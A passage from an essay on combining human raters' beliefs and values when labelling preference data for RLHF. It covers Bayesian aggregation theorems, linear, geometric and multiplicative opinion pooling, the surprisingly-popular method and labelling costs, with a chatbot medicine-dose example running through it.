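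Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. The group must choose by expected value, as its members do, and respect their unanimous preferences. If it has to respect only strict preferences that everyone shares, it must adopt one person's beliefs or one person's values. If it must also follow those who have a preference whenever everyone else is indifferent, generally no group beliefs and values meet the conditions. These results assume that people's beliefs and values vary enough. When everyone has the same values, as the ten raters do, the mixed terms equal people's own terms, so averaging the beliefs can never overrule a unanimous preference.

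Preference labels make the problem harder because they don't show what raters believe. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin imagines an insurer who doesn't know how to ask experts for probabilities and can only ask which policies they prefer. A developer who collects comparisons is in a similar position. The conflict disappears if we let the value of an outcome depend freely on the circumstances in which it occurs, but then the experts' choices no longer reveal their beliefs.

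Letting people hold a range of probabilities instead of an exact figure doesn't avoid the problem either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reports that a condition closely related to the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes even when everyone has the same range.

### Counting only agreement that rests on shared beliefs

One solution is to apply the Pareto principle in fewer cases, since the full principle causes the trouble. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue for this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* with the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each should fight only if he is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure of winning. Both are at least 85% sure. They can't both be right to be so confident, and Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society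 to approve the duel just because both men want it.

One proposal is that society should respect people's shared preferences only between options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. The formal condition covers only indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. This condition provably holds if and only if the group's values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs. Values and beliefs can then be averaged separately.

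A condition about shared beliefs can restrict how a group handles conflicting ones. The proof begins with an event that everyone considers exactly 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it also puts the event at 50%. Applying this to every such event shows that the group's beliefs must be a weighted average of its members' beliefs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so weighting the ten raters equally is an extra decision. Without further conditions, some weights could even be negative, or one person could have all the weight.

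People can also agree on a probability for opposite reasons. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that the 2004 condition still counts such agreement. For example, one rater might think that 10% of people asking about the medicine are teenagers and that 80% of those teenagers are at risk, while another thinks the figures are 80% and 10%. If both assume nobody else is at risk, they put the overall share at 8% and choose the direct answer. But a company that averaged their estimates of each figure would get 45% × 45%, or about 20%, and choose the guarded answer.

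Even a unanimous belief may be one that nobody should adopt. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains a few white balls and many black ones, look at it and put it back. Each then says how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If 10% of the balls are white, someone who drew a white one will say 10%, because the other person probably drew black. When both say 10%, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is certainly even. Raters could likewise agree on a wrong judgment when they check a calculation that contains two sign errors. If each rater finds a different error, both will probably mark the final figure as wrong, although it is correct because the errors cancel out.

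*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection, that the 2004 condition can require society to follow a shared preference that everyone would give up after pooling their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool that information. This is a good argument for collecting raters' reasons as well as their probabilities, because nobody could discover the two sign errors from two reports of "10%".

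### Choosing a way to average beliefs

If the company can't measure the share of unsafe askers and has to pool its raters' estimates, the result depends heavily on the formula. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares three kinds. Linear pooling is the ordinary average, with or without weights. Geometric pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is a geometric average of the odds. For the ten raters, the pooled odds are (1/19)^0.6 × (1/3)^0.4, or about 0.11, which is a probability of 9.9%.

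Multiplicative pooling treats each rater's opinion as a separate piece of evidence. It starts from the belief that all the raters shared before seeing their own evidence, then multiplies in what each one learned. If all ten raters started at 5%, the six still at 5% have learned nothing, while each of the four now at 25% has found evidence that multiplied the odds by 6.3. If they all started at 25%, the four have learned nothing, and each of the six has found evidence that askers are safe.

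| Method | Pooled share of unsafe askers | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13% | Guarded |
| Geometric | 9.9% | Direct |
| Multiplicative, starting from 5% | 98.8% | Guarded |
| Multiplicative, starting from 25% | Less than 0.001% | Direct |

Dietrich and List think a company can defend the linear average as a fair representation of what people think, but not as the best estimate of the truth. They recommend geometric pooling for people who have the same information but interpret it differently, as they might after a thorough discussion, and multiplicative pooling for people whose information doesn't overlap. If several experts each reach 90% on separate evidence, the group should be more than 90% sure, and averaging can't produce that result. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, also favour multiplicative pooling over averaging, because someone who takes in several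 opinions this way reaches the same result whatever order they come in. By their formula, a reader who thinks a claim is 40% likely and learns that a columnist puts it at 80% should move to about 73%, rather than the 60% that averaging would give.

Each method can fail badly. The 98.8% in the table holds only if the four raters found independent evidence. If they all moderated the same forum, they have one piece of evidence between them, and counting it four times is a serious mistake. The figures also come from experience with pharmacy customers and forum members, who may not resemble the chatbot's users, and no formula can correct for that.

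With geometric pooling, a single rater who puts the share of unsafe askers at exactly zero makes the pooled share zero. The result also depends on how the company divides the question. Suppose it asks separately about teenagers and confused adults, and the six say 4% and 1% while the four say 5% and 20%. Everyone's total is unchanged, but the pooled share falls from 9.9% to 8.2%. The linear average stays at 13%, so one practical advantage of linear pooling is that nobody can shift the result by dividing the question differently.

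Linear pooling gives different results depending on whether the company averages the raters' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all ten raters learn something about an asker that is three times as likely if the asker is unsafe than if the asker is safe. The six move from 5% to about 14% and the four from 25% to 50%, for an average of 28%. But if the company averages first and then updates the 13%, it gets 31%. The results differ because updating the average by Bayes' rule gives more weight to the raters who thought the evidence likelier beforehand, while averaging afterward keeps the weights fixed.

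Dietrich shows that this inconsistency can change a decision. In a new version of the duel, the two men learn that one of them doesn't have a better weapon. The duel is worth −0.19 to the group if it averages their beliefs after the news, but +0.08 if it averages them before and then applies Bayes' rule. Geometric pooling gives the same result in either order. Dietrich proves that, under fairly mild conditions and with at least three possible states of the world, a group can choose by expected value and also update by Bayes' rule only if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. A company that keeps learning about its users has some reason to care about this, but its choice of formula matters less than whether its raters know anything about those users.

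### Asking raters to predict the vote

Another method is designed to find correct answers that only a minority knows. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, most people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know that it's Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia. Philadelphia therefore gets fewer votes than predicted and Harrisburg gets more, so the method selects Harrisburg.

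Suppose 90% of people would name Philadelphia as Pennsylvania's capital if it were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. People who know these two figures, but not which case is real, will predict something in between. If the actual vote is 60%, it falls below their prediction, which is evidence that Philadelphia is not the capital even though most people named it. Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking for these predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers.

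Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. The art results show how voting can lose information that individuals have. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. This happens because everyone knows that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for each person.

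The company could ask its ten raters whether more than one in eight askers are unsafe. Four would say "yes". If the raters had predicted, on average, that only 25% would say "yes", then "yes" is surprisingly popular, and the company should give the guarded answer. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer makes sense if the four know something unusual and realise that it's unusual. But people often assume that others see what they see. If the six predict that 10% will say "yes" and the four predict 90%, the average prediction is 42%. The actual share is 40%, so "no" wins by two points. The outcome then depends on how much each group overestimates its own support.

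The method also needs a question with a correct answer. If raters are deciding how much weight to give a poisoning, a surprisingly popular view is only more common than people predicted, which is no reason to adopt it. Prelec and colleagues point out that even on factual questions, the answer that best fits people's evidence may be wrong. Rankings are also harder to use in practice because four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, and few people could predict how common each order would be. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues adapt the method to rankings in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*

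### Matching the treatment to the cause

No single formula suits every disagreement, so a company should first find out what kind it has.

| Cause of the disagreement | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs about a fact | Verdicts change when raters learn the fact | Measure the fact and supply it |
| Different pictures of the user | Raters agree more when the prompt describes the user | Specify the user |
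| Different values | Raters still disagree when they accept the same facts | Use a fair rule or several models |
| Different readings of the question | Raters define its key words differently | Rewrite the question |
| No settled opinion | A rater's answers change from one occasion to the next without a pattern | Drop the labels or give them less weight |

Ghafouri and colleagues offer a similar scheme. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, fix the instrument when it causes the disagreement, collect constructed preferences more carefully, and train on real preferences with methods that represent several points of view. The scheme has no separate category for mistaken beliefs, so a company that followed it would preserve any mistake that a rater made consistently.

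It also matters whether the company resolves differences in belief before it combines the ratings. Suppose the six raters who chose the direct answer are as before, but the four who chose the guarded one had different reasons. Three think that 25% of askers are unsafe. The fourth thinks that 5% are, but scores the harm at −300 instead of −40. The company then measures the share at 2%. The three should switch to the direct answer. The fourth should not, because for this rater the direct answer is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 300 = 3.8 and the guarded one 3.96. The six-to-four vote becomes nine to one, and the remaining objection is about values. If the company had gone straight to a fair voting rule or a set of models, it would have represented a minority of four instead of one.

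Writing two versions of the prompt, each specifying a different user, turns a confused disagreement into two easy ratings and one factual question. Nearly all raters should choose the direct answer if the prompt describes an adult with a headache, and the guarded one if it describes a distressed teenager. But real users often don't say who they are, so unless the model asks, the company still needs to know how common each kind of user is to decide what to tell a stranger.

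Separating facts from values also lets a company weight raters differently on each. A poisons specialist's judgment should count for more than other raters' on how often people take too much of a medicine, but not on how bad it is to deny an adult a straight answer. If each rater casts a single vote covering both questions, the company has to give the specialist extra weight on both or on neither.

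Work on RLHF has begun to include parts of this approach, such as the belief-based formula of Dandekar and colleagues and the consistency checks of Ghafouri and colleagues. A company would still need to combine the beliefs of many raters, and would have to choose between linear and geometric pooling to do so.

### Whether to trust what raters say they believe

A rater who simply dislikes the direct answer may claim that 25% of askers are unsafe because that sounds like a better reason to rate it low. Asking for the estimate before showing the answers helps, but an experienced rater can guess what the answers will be.

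Observing how raters respond to new information is safer. The company could tell a random half of them that the measured share is 2%. If a rater who had said 25% still chooses the guarded answer, the estimate didn't decide the verdict. That rater may care more about harm, or may have had no clear reason. The rater may also distrust the company's figure, with some reason if the company wants its chatbot to refuse less often. An outside body could publish the figure, or the company could show raters how it measured the share.

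Averaging beliefs also rewards exaggeration. If nine raters say 5% and one who wants the guarded answer says 100%, the average is 14.5% and that rater gets the guarded answer, even though a vote would have gone nine to one against it. Using the median, which is still 5%, would prevent this. If the company will measure the share later, it can also pay raters according to how close they came. For questions that nobody will check, Prelec and colleagues point to a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, raters then do best by answering honestly, although they would have to understand the scheme or trust it.

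### Who decides what counts as a fact

The plan of measuring facts and collecting values has a longer history in economics. The ex post school, as Mongin calls it, includes the economist Peter Hammond. It takes a group's values from its members and the probabilities from whoever decides for the group. Mongin objects that the school doesn't say where the decider should get those probabilities, a question a company can answer in part by measuring. A harder objection to answer, which Mongin takes from John Broome and others, is that outcomes are never really final, because each one leads to further uncertain outcomes.

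In the medicine table, the score of −40 for giving the figure to the wrong person includes a guess about what happens next, even though it looks like a value. A rater who scores it at −300 may care more about a poisoning, or may think that an overdose of this medicine usually kills. The company could tell raters how often an overdose kills and ask them to score again. It could then ask how many survivors suffer lasting harm, and so on, but at some point it has to stop and call whatever is left a value.

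The company also has to define "unsafe". The share counted as unsafe might be 2% if the word means ending up in hospital and 15% if it means taking any more than the leaflet advises. With a fixed score of −40, these figures favour different answers, so whoever chooses the definition could decide the result. To prevent this, raters should score the harm only after seeing the definition, since most people would give a stomach ache a much milder score than a hospital stay.

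A company may also be tempted to call an inconvenient value a factual error. A fairer rule would be to overrule raters on the facts only when both sides have agreed in advance on what evidence would settle the question. Under that rule, the share of askers who end up in hospital is a factual question, but whether adults have a right to a straight answer is not. Whether cold replies drive people away from a chatbot could become a factual question if somebody ran the study.

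### What it costs to ask

Suppose a company has four raters judge each of 10,000 comparisons, at Lambert's estimate of about $1 per label. If asking about beliefs and values adds another dollar per label, asking every rater about every comparison would double the bill from $40,000 to $80,000. Most of the extra money would be wasted, because many comparisons involve no important question of fact. One measurement can also serve many prompts. For example, the share of unsafe askers matters for every question about doses.

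The company should ask the extra questions about disputed pairs and about some pairs on which everyone agreed, with the latter chosen at random from sensitive topics. Asking only about disputed pairs would be cheaper, but the company would then never find raters who agree for opposite reasons, as in the home-birth example. Covering 500 pairs, half of each kind, would add $2,000, or 5% of the original budget.
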